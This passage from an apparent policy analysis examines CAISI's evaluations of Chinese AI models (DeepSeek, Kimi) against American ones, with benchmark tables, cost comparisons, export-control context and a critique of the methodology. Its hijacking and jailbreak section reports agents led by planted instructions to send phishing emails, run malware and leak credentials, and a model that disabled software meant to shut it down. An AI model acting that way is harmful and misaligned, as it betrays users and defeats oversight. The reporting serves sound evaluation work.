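| Test advanced American models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons | Leads, in partnership with developers |
| Assess adversaries' AI for backdoors and foreign influence, and compare capabilities, adoption and competition | Leads, with national security agencies |
| Test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and publish results "as appropriate" | Leads |
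| Hold meetings on evaluation for agencies and researchers at least twice a year | Hosts |
| Write guidelines for agencies that run their own evaluations, and bring AI into standards for incident response | Shares the work with the rest of NIST |
| Build and update national security evaluations (listed twice) | Works with security agencies and research institutions |
| Collect and distribute intelligence on foreign AI projects | Works with the intelligence agencies, Energy and the White House |
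| Help American developers protect their technology from hackers and insiders | Works with Defense, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies |
| Set technical standards for high-security data centers | Works with Defense, the intelligence agencies and the White House |
| Research how models work internally and how to control them | Assists the Defense Department's research agency |
| Run a hackathon to find flaws in AI systems | One of several organizers |
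| Share information about AI security threats | Assists Homeland Security |
| Write an intelligence community standard on AI assurance | Consulted by the Director of National Intelligence |
| Revise the government's instructions for responding to cyber incidents | One of the offices that agencies' security chiefs would have to consult, as appropriate |
| Recruit leading AI researchers | One of the offices that would get them |

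The plan's export control work goes to Commerce as a department:

- **Chip location.** Commerce and two White House offices are to explore using features built into advanced chips to check that they are not in countries of concern.
- **Enforcement.** Commerce is to work with intelligence officials to find out where smugglers are diverting chips, and then increase checks on how buyers use them, especially in countries without a BIS export control officer.
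- **Components.** Commerce is to develop controls on the sub-systems of chipmaking machines. The United States and its allies already control the major machines but not many of their parts.
- **Allies.** Commerce, with State or Defense, is to persuade allies to adopt matching controls. If they sell what American companies may not, the plan suggests secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to some goods made abroad with American technology.
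- **Promotion.** Commerce is to collect proposals from groups of companies for packages of American chips, models and software to sell to allies.

The plan names BIS only in its mention of the export control officer. Much of the rest of this list would fall to BIS anyway, because it writes and enforces the controls.

None of the plan's recommended actions names both CAISI and BIS or gives CAISI a part in export controls, though several come close. CAISI would help collect intelligence on foreign AI projects, and Commerce would work with intelligence officials on chip smuggling, so both kinds of information would pass through the same department. Vivek Chilukuri discussed the proposal for CAISI to help collect intelligence in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a set of notes by researchers at the Center for a New American Security. He observed that intelligence agencies usually look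 abroad while Commerce looks at home, and that the government rarely combines their analyses. The plan would bring CAISI and the intelligence agencies together, but it does not provide for the results to reach export officials.

More surprisingly, the plan assigns chip location to Commerce without mentioning NIST. Before BIS relies on a chip to report where it is, somebody has to find out how accurate the report is and whether a smuggler can fake it, which is a measurement problem. BIS could also write the standards for high-security data centers into its rules, as it had done with FedRAMP High, but the plan does not suggest this.

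The White House proposed requiring agencies' security chiefs to consult CAISI, among others, about cyber incidents "as appropriate". There is no similar proposal for export licenses, new chip controls or the Entity List.

### Whether the testing survived or its purpose changed

Many observers concluded that little more than the center's name had changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said its primary role was "more or less the same". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, said the change continued the institute's "core mission under a new name", in a statement posted by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The group credited this continuity to support from both parties, industry and the public. It wanted the testing to continue, so it had some reason to hold the administration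 to the most reassuring interpretation of the change.

The Action Plan strengthened this view. It restored some subjects the June statement had left out, including nuclear risks and research on controlling AI systems, and acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced an output. It also assigned the campaign against foreign AI regulation to the State and Commerce departments without mentioning CAISI. In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, welcomed the plan's attention to weapons risks and the center's role in setting standards.

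Others thought the purpose had changed. The day after the announcement, Carvao said the administration had confirmed its commitment to standards and moved the emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". A month later, Carvao (2025) was much more critical, seeing a turn away from long-term risk reduction and public accountability and toward "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all".

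He could point to the January order, which made dominance the aim of AI policy, and to the new tasks in the June statement. He could also point to the Action Plan, which directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. The plan also called for CAISI to test Chinese models for political bias and publish the results as appropriate, but did not mention publishing the tests of American models for dangerous capabilities. There are good reasons to keep some of those results secret, since a detailed report on how a model helps to make a weapon could be dangerous. But if the center followed the plan literally, the public would learn much less about the flaws of American models than about those of Chinese ones.

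The two views are compatible, because a test of hacking skill works the same way whatever its purpose. The center kept its methods, its agreements and probably most of its staff, as the first view holds, but there was a change in which models it would examine and who would use the results, as the second holds. The second view somewhat exaggerates the contrast, since Biden's officials had also wanted to promote American AI, and BIS had defended its 2024 reporting rule mainly on industrial grounds.

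The change of purpose made the center more useful for export controls. The old institute studied whether American models were dangerous, which mattered to BIS mainly for the controls on model weights that it had just abandoned. The new center would also study how good Chinese models were and how widely people used them, which bears directly on the disputed question of whether chip controls were working. Caleb Withers, another CNAS researcher, wrote in July that Chinese open-weight models were more capable and more widely used than American ones. The center now had the job of checking such claims, and it published its first results at the end of September.

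## September to December 2025: the first published tests of Chinese models

On September 30, 2025, about ten weeks after being assigned such tests in the Action Plan, CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. DeepSeek had startled the American industry in January, when its R1 model performed well despite a low reported training cost. The evaluation was the first comprehensive comparison of DeepSeek with the leading American models published by a US agency, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

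CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The DeepSeek models were R1, an update called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1, all open-weight. The American models were Anthropic's Opus 4 and three from OpenAI: GPT-5, the smaller and cheaper GPT-5 mini, and gpt-oss, the only open-weight model of the four. Thirteen benchmarks measured performance, and the rest presumably covered security and political content. Some of the 19 benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other agencies.

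CAISI may have chosen models from OpenAI and Anthropic because both companies had signed testing agreements with it in 2024. It left out Google, Meta and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* pointed out that xAI's model Grok had produced misinformation and hateful language. Including Grok might have made the American models look worse on some of the tests.

### Software, hacking, science and mathematics

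In the performance tests, CAISI measured the share of tasks each model solved. The science and mathematics tasks were exam questions. In the software and hacking tasks, the model worked as an agent that could take actions such as running commands. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent must fix real past bugs in open-source software. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, and CVE-Bench tests whether an agent can exploit known flaws in web applications.

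In December CAISI republished eight of the scores alongside those of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 26.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 16.7 | 40.0 |
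| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 25.4 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 82.7 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 72.6 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 75.0 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 58.3 | 84.3 |

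NIST reported that the gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model. The gap was much larger in hacking than in software engineering. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4 was 12 percentage points ahead of V3.1 and solved about 22 percent more tasks. On the two hacking benchmarks, the best American model was 30 and 34 points ahead and solved over 80 percent more.

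The gap in hacking scores is too wide to be chance. If the 40 Cybench exercises are a random sample of such problems, the standard error is about 7 points for GPT-5 and 8 for V3.1, and the gap is more than three times the standard error of the difference. NIST checked records of its Cybench tests and found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up the answer online, but none for R1, R1-0528 or Opus 4. Even if GPT-5 lost credit for a whole exercise in each case, its score would fall only to 66 percent.

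An agent's score also depends on how the testers set up the agent, such as how long they let it work. NIST later acknowledged that its scores on SWE-bench Verified run lower than other evaluators'. The models' ranking is therefore more trustworthy than their percentages, as long as CAISI ran them all the same way.

GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight benchmarks, but V3.1 scored higher than Opus 4 on both mathematics tests and, by a meaningless half point, on GPQA. It also beat gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, on everything except hacking. A company choosing between these two open-weight models would therefore generally have got better performance from the Chinese one.

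### The cost comparison

Developers usually charge by the token, but models can need different numbers of tokens to finish the same job. A model that costs $1 per million tokens and needs three million is more expensive to use than one that costs $2 per million and needs one million. CAISI therefore compared the cost of whole tasks. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that the total included retries and the use of software tools.

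On this measure, GPT-5 mini cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across the 13 performance benchmarks. The measure is a sensible way to compare prices, and the result undercut the common belief that DeepSeek's low list prices made it the cheaper choice.

The figure comes from a single American model, although NIST wrote in its heading that DeepSeek models cost more than "comparable U.S. models". CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news site, noted that CAISI had used the prices of online services and left out the cost of running a model on one's own machines, which is a main reason to download open weights. It also noted that CAISI had not tested DeepSeek's newer, cheaper models.

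When the center tested a later DeepSeek model in 2026, it found that DeepSeek had become the cheaper option. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) listed cost first among the reasons American companies were adopting Chinese models, and also cited customization and performance close to the best.

### Hijacked agents and jailbreaks

CAISI ran two kinds of attack, agent hijacking and jailbreaks. In agent hijacking, an outsider hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's instructions. The victim is normally the user. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the victims are other people.

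CAISI had developed its hijacking tests on American models. NIST had earlier described testing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AgentDojo, an open-source testing system from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates four settings (an office, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank) and gives the agent tools in each. The agent comes across planted instructions while doing an ordinary task, and the testers count how often it carries them out.

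In the DeepSeek evaluation, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading American models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

A ratio like this can mislead when the smaller number is close to zero, since 12 times 1 percent is much less alarming than 12 times 5 percent. Ticong gives one pair of underlying rates. The original R1 tried to send out a user's security codes in 37 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent for the American models, a ratio of about nine. A rate of 37 percent is far too high for a company that wants to let an agent read its email.

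For the jailbreak test, CAISI combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreaking technique and counted how many each model answered. R1-0528 answered 94 percent, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. The test conditions may not have been equal, however. Ticong reports that CAISI ran the models from downloaded weights on its own machines. That can only be true of the open-weight models, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini or Opus 4. Testers normally use those models through the developers' online services, which may filter requests before they reach the model. CAISI may therefore have compared a DeepSeek model without such filters to American models with them. That is still a fair comparison for a business choosing between the two, but it is weaker evidence of how well each company trained its model to refuse.

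AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported in October 2026 that a Chinese AI safety group had found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones. The group also found that the model could still follow deceptive instructions during long tasks and disable software meant to shut it down.

### How to score a party narrative

NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI measured this by asking politically sensitive questions and comparing the answers with a list of party talking points. In December CAISI defined a model's score as the average percentage of the talking points that the model agrees with when it answers a question. For example, if the list has four talking points for a question about Taiwan and the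 answer repeats one of them, that answer scores 25 percent.

The absolute rates in the September evaluation were low. Ticong reports 5 percent for DeepSeek V3.1 in English and 12 percent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's rate was about twice the American rate in English and at least four times as high in Chinese. The American rate is a useful baseline because a model can agree with a few talking points without having learned any propaganda.

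The testers have to decide which party claims to include in the list of talking points. Some are plainly false, such as denials of well-documented events. Others concern disputed territory or the merits of a policy, and a US government office that calls one of these misleading is partly making a political judgment. The score also depends on how many talking points the testers list and how they count answers that only partly agree with one.

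A list of claims can miss subtler kinds of propaganda as well. Months before the evaluation, China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) argued that testers should do more than push DeepSeek to cross political red lines. Chinese officials also guide opinion by emphasizing convenient facts and drowning out inconvenient ones. A long, accurate answer about economic growth in Tibet that omits arrests there may repeat no false claims. A refusal repeats none either, so a heavily censored model could score well unless the testers account for refusals.

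Still, other researchers using different questions reached similar results. In June 2025, China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* cited data showing that R1-0528 was the most tightly controlled version DeepSeek had released. The data came from SpeechMap.ai, a nonprofit that tests how models handle political speech. By December, CAISI had found that R1-0528 was the most censored of the Chinese models it had tested.

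The censorship is in the model itself, not only in DeepSeek's app. *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, from CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, describes research that found it in copies of R1 running on the researchers' own computers. It also reports that the security company CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote insecure code about 19 percent of the time, and that politically sensitive details in the request, such as a note that the code was for use in Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to 50 percent. If that is right, testing security and politics separately, as CAISI did, could miss a danger that appears only when the two are combined.

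### Hartford's objections

The most detailed attack on the evaluation came from Eric Hartford, who makes "uncensored" open-weight models and so has a stake in the argument. His main complaint in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* is that CAISI conflated three ways of using a model. Using DeepSeek's own app sends data to servers in China, while downloading the weights and running them at home sends nothing to anyone. A customer of an American hosting company has to trust that company, but not DeepSeek.

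Hartford is right that these differ, and that the privacy risk comes from DeepSeek's own service. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* likewise lists users' ability to adapt a model and keep control of their data as an advantage of open weights. Hartford also writes that the evaluation contains no evidence of backdoors or of models secretly sending data. CAISI's announcement reports none, though looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems was one of CAISI's tasks.

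As Hartford says, the weights send nothing by themselves. But the hijacking result still applies no matter whose computer the model runs on, because an outsider can trick an agent built on the weights into giving away passwords if it reads email and has internet access.

He makes several other objections:

- **Missing models.** Hartford wanted to see other open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and France's Mistral, because he suspects that all such models have weak safeguards. CAISI did include gpt-oss, which Hartford himself calls very easy to jailbreak. A separate jailbreak score for gpt-oss would help to settle the point, but NIST combined the American models into one figure.
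- **Private benchmarks.** Nobody outside can reproduce a test without the questions. On the other hand, developers can train on published questions, so private ones may give a more honest score. CAISI used both kinds.
- **American bias.** CAISI counted Chinese party narratives and did not look for American ones. Its results therefore show that DeepSeek leans further toward the party than American models do, and don't show that the American models are neutral.
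- **Older models.** Hartford asks how easily the first American models would have given in to jailbreaks. This is his weakest point, because a business choosing a model in 2025 had no reason to consider one from 2020.

Hartford also dismisses the cost finding as a claim about price per token with no method behind it, but he misunderstands what CAISI measured. He concludes that the evaluation was industrial policy in disguise. CAISI does not appear to have replied publicly.

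### What Lutnick made of the results

NIST's announcement quotes Lutnick before giving the detailed findings. He said the report was clear "that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He added that this weakness "isn't just technical" and shows "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI was much more careful. According to MeriTalk, it described its results as preliminary and wrote that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations". It also wrote that including a model in the report did not mean the model was superior, on any specific task or in general.

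Lutnick's claims about hacking and security were fairly well supported, since DeepSeek trailed far behind in both. He went beyond the data in other ways. DeepSeek's V3.1 scored about one point below the best American model on MMLU-Pro and beat two of the American models in mathematics. CAISI had tested models from only one Chinese company, so its results could not support claims about foreign AI in general, which includes models from allies such as France. Lutnick also called reliance on foreign AI dangerous, while CAISI had found that DeepSeek's shortcomings "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security.

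The announcement also leaned toward his view. Its opening lines place DeepSeek behind American models in adoption, but its only adoption figure is a rise of nearly 1,000 percent in downloads of DeepSeek models since January. Ticong adds that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. That was about 25 percent more than the American open-weight model had received in its first month.

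Commerce used its own testers' results to promote American products. It does not seem to have suppressed awkward findings, since the key findings include the rapid growth of DeepSeek's user base. But many people would have read the Secretary's summary without looking at the scores.

### Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025. CAISI tested it that month and published a short evaluation on December 12, this time without a statement from Lutnick. CAISI found that the model was the most capable from any Chinese developer when it was released, but behind the leading American models.

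CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on V3.1. It gained an average of about four points across the eight benchmarks in the table. Most of the gain came from mathematics, science and one of the two hacking benchmarks; on the other, Cybench, it scored the same as V3.1. It scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics test, but in software and hacking it remained behind both GPT-5 and Opus 4, which were already several months old.

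Kimi K2 Thinking's censorship depended heavily on language. In Chinese, the model agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, roughly the same as R1-0528. In English it agreed with 7 percent, and in Spanish and Arabic with even fewer. These percentages are not comparable with those from September, because CAISI had since added more questions and talking points.

After a month, the model had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, therefore had more than twice as many downloads in its first month as R1, the Chinese model that had caused such alarm. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because a hosting company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers.

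CAISI saw "growing depth" in China's AI industry, which complicates talk of American dominance. It saw more companies producing models that matched the best in China and the best open-weight models anywhere.

### What the tests meant for export controls

Neither NIST's announcement about DeepSeek nor the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation discusses chips, recommends an export control, or proposes restrictions on the Chinese models. Representative Darin LaHood, the first politician to use the DeepSeek results, told Axios he hoped they would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

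Outsiders soon applied the results to export controls anyway. Between DeepSeek's R1 in January and V3.1 in August, the share of tasks solved rose from 25 to 55 percent on SWE-bench Verified and from 17 to 40 percent on Cybench. In *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, took this improvement as proof that the existing chip controls were insufficient. He wanted Commerce to restrict more exports, including chip design software, and to hire more people to enforce the rules.

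An opponent could use the same scores to argue that the controls had failed and were only costing American companies sales. A supporter who thought the existing rules were adequate could reply that DeepSeek was still behind, especially in hacking. The tests can't settle the disagreement because they don't show how good DeepSeek's models would have been with unrestricted access to chips.

It would also help to know which chips DeepSeek had used. Burnham mentions allegations, still unproven, that it obtained restricted Nvidia H100s through shell companies in Southeast Asia. If it did, its progress is better evidence about smuggling than about whether the controls cover the right chips. BIS is responsible for investigating such shipments, but neither of CAISI's publications mentions any contribution from the bureau.

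## May to July 2026: measuring how far Chinese models trail

On May 1, 2026, about a week after DeepSeek released its V4 models, CAISI (2026) reported that the strongest of them, V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the leading American models. This capability lag is the time between the release of a leading US model and the release of a Chinese model that performs equally well. A lag in months is easier to use in arguments about export controls than a table of benchmark scores, but it depends on more choices by the testers.

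CAISI called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested. V4's weights are open, so CAISI ran it on rented Nvidia H200 and B200 chips, using the settings DeepSeek recommended.

### Nine benchmarks in five fields

The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved, with CAISI's overall score in the last row. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the strongest of the American models, and GPT-5.4 mini was a small, cheap one.

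| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
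| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All five | Overall score in points | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

Two of the nine benchmarks were held out, meaning that developers could not have trained their models on the tasks. One was PortBench, a test built by CAISI in which an agent must rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. The other was a restricted set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, though a few outside parties may have seen the puzzles.

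V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and on FrontierScience, which consists of olympiad problems and research questions. It was far behind on both held-out benchmarks. It did no better than GPT-5.4 mini in hacking.

### How CAISI turned the scores into one number

A plain average of these percentages would be misleading, because five points are harder to gain on some benchmarks than on others. CAISI therefore adapted item response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. It treated AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions, using results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

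The method assumes that the probability p of a model solving a task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. It works as follows.

1. Each model gets a single number for its ability, and each task a single number for its difficulty.
2. Subtract the difficulty from the ability.
3. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference into a probability. If ability and difficulty are equal, the model solves the task half the time. If ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73 percent of the time, and if it is one unit lower, 27 percent.
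4. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best match the successes and failures the testers recorded. Each of the five fields counts equally, and so does each benchmark within a field.
5. CAISI converts the abilities into points, on a scale similar to chess ratings. A lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task.

Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a model that succeeds 80 percent of the time has odds of 4. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so a given lead in points multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, easy or hard.

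GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, a difference of 460 points, or 2.3 steps of 200. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are therefore 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times V4's. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 12.5, which gives GPT-5.5 a success probability of 12.5 / 13.5, or about 93 percent.

On a benchmark where V4 scores 50 percent, GPT-5.5 would usually score less than 93, because most benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. If V4 solves half of the tasks 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time, it averages 50 percent. GPT-5.5 would then solve the easy half 99 percent of the time and the hard half 58 percent of the time, for an average of about 79. CAISI found similar scores on ARC-AGI-2, 46 percent for V4 and 79 percent for GPT-5.5.

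The formula fits some other results less well. On FrontierScience, GPT-5.5 was only five points ahead of V4. V4 is nearly level in mathematics and science but far behind in hacking, and a single score for overall ability can't show this difference because it averages the two gaps.

### From points to months

CAISI plotted each model's score against its release date and drew one trend line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

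If GPT-5 and V4 are level, the leading American models gained about 460 points in the roughly eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 a month. CAISI's margin of error for V4's score is 28 points either way, or about two weeks of progress at that pace. But that margin does not account for uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks, and CAISI gave no margin for the eight-month gap.

The lag in months can stay the same while the gap in points grows. A developer eight months behind leaders who gain 30 points a month is 240 points behind. If the leaders speed up to 60 points a month and the lag stays at eight months, the gap doubles to 480. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* read CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap and contrasted it with an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, on which the gap had stayed fairly constant. CAISI says only that the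 American lead "tends to" be about eight months.

### Other estimates of the lag

CAISI presented its result as a correction of DeepSeek's. It wrote that, by DeepSeek's own scores, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek had claimed less than that. Its technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compared V4 with five other models on 22 benchmarks, and V4 came first on three. DeepSeek wrote that V4 trailed the best models in reasoning by "approximately 3 to 6 months". In its internal tests of agents, V4 approached the level of Opus 4.5, which was five months old. CAISI's estimate of eight months therefore differs from DeepSeek's three to six by much less than CAISI's contrast with two months suggests.

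Two other organizations published estimates that can be compared with CAISI's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmarks into its own index. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured only hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, it tested V4 on 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a company's network.

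| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | V4 in five fields | About 8 months |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4 in reasoning | 3 to 6 months |
| UK AISI | V4 on short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | V4 in a simulated network attack | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models since January 2026, from any country | 4 months on average |

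CAISI's estimate is toward the high end but is not an outlier. The last row also shows that the estimates depend heavily on the conversion from points to months. Epoch AI found an average gap in points similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the two models that define CAISI's eight-month estimate, but the corresponding lag on Epoch's index was only four months.

All of these estimates compare public releases. If an American company withholds its best model for several months, the measured lag shrinks even though no Chinese developer has made any progress.

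### How well the eight months hold up

CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, which addresses the most obvious suspicion, that it picked tests on which a Chinese model would do badly. But one of its charts compares DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks with only those CAISI benchmarks on which V4 trailed. The eight-month estimate avoids this flaw because CAISI based it on the whole set.

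The weights are still open to question, even though CAISI chose the benchmarks in advance. Hacking and abstract reasoning each counted for a fifth of the total, and V4 took only one benchmark in each. PortBench was one of two in software. If CAISI applied its weights to the nine benchmarks in the table, the three on which V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 percentage points counted for half of V4's score, while the three mathematics benchmarks together counted for a fifth. An equally reasonable weighting could have shortened the estimated lag by a month or two. The hacking result is also partly an estimate, because CAISI tested V4 on only some of the 285 exercises and used the statistical model to infer the rest.

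SWE-bench Verified was an odd choice by then. OpenAI had said in February 2026 that it was no longer a good measure, because models had seen some of its problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites later work by Liu and colleagues, who found that statistical tests could no longer rank the top entries. But leaving the benchmark out would probably have made DeepSeek V4's measured lag longer, because V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by seven points on SWE-bench Verified and by 34 on PortBench.

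The way CAISI ran its agents is a better reason to doubt the result. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and keeps track of its work. Liu and colleagues found that the same model's score on SWE-bench Verified could vary by up to 30 percentage points depending on the scaffold. CAISI used one simple scaffold and the same token budget for every model on each benchmark, which is fair in one sense, but a scaffold can suit one model better than another. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI's score for V4 was almost seven points below the one in DeepSeek's paper, while its score for Opus 4.6 was only two points below. UK AISI acknowledged a related problem in its own tests, which it thought slightly underestimated open-weight models because it had not tried to maximize their performance.

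To rule out errors in its setup, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result of 90 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. This is good evidence that CAISI had installed the model correctly. It is weaker evidence on the question of scaffolds, because answering a science question does not require one.

Some statisticians have doubts about the method itself. Exams typically have thousands of students and a few dozen questions, whereas AI tests have a few dozen models and thousands of tasks. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions and found that the estimation tools able to handle large benchmarks could rank models unreliably when there were few of them. According to *Model or Scaffold?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues also warned that 30 test takers are too few to recover the properties of individual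 tasks well. CAISI had only 35, but it used the simplest version of the method, which should reduce the problem because it estimates only one number for each task. The difference between GPT-5.5 and V4 is so large that such errors are unlikely to reverse it. They matter more for the claim that V4 is level with GPT-5 rather than with a model released two or three months later.

V4 was probably four to nine months behind overall, and further behind in hacking and unfamiliar tasks than in mathematics.

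### The price of V4

In September 2025 CAISI had reported that an American model was cheaper to use than DeepSeek's. This time it found that V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. CAISI left two benchmarks out of the comparison because its method could not yet handle PortBench's scoring and technical problems had spoiled GPT-5.4 mini's run on ARC-AGI-2.

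To compare costs fairly, CAISI removed every American model that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini was left. This filter removed the American models that would have looked most expensive, so it made the American side look better than a wider comparison would have. UK AISI compared V4 with Opus 4.5, a model of similar skill at short hacking tasks. On tasks that both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 cost 28 cents, at the developers' advertised prices.

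The list prices help explain why the result varied so much between benchmarks. V4 cost $1.74 per million tokens of new input and $3.48 per million tokens of output, while GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 and $4.50. A job with a million tokens of each would cost almost the same on either model. But V4 cost only about 1.5 cents per million tokens for input it had already processed, a fifth of GPT-5.4 mini's price. Agents repeatedly reprocess their earlier work, so this discount can affect the cost of running them more than the other two prices do.

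CAISI listed this result among its three key findings, under a heading about V4 costing less than other models of similar capability. A center that served only American companies would have had good reason to omit it or choose a different comparison. This is probably the best evidence from 2026 that the center could publish a result the Commerce Department would not have wanted.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

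Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and promised to publish its weights by July 27. On July 23, CAISI and the UK's AISI published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used two main tests.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn a software flaw it is told about into a working attack. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model earns credit for each stage, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes, which amounts to taking over the target.

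The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Chinese, open-weight) | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into a full takeover | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
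| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was thus the best open-weight model at hacking, but well behind the American leaders. The gap on full takeovers is too large to be chance. A model that fails all 41 attempts would probably succeed on no more than about 7 percent of similar tasks.

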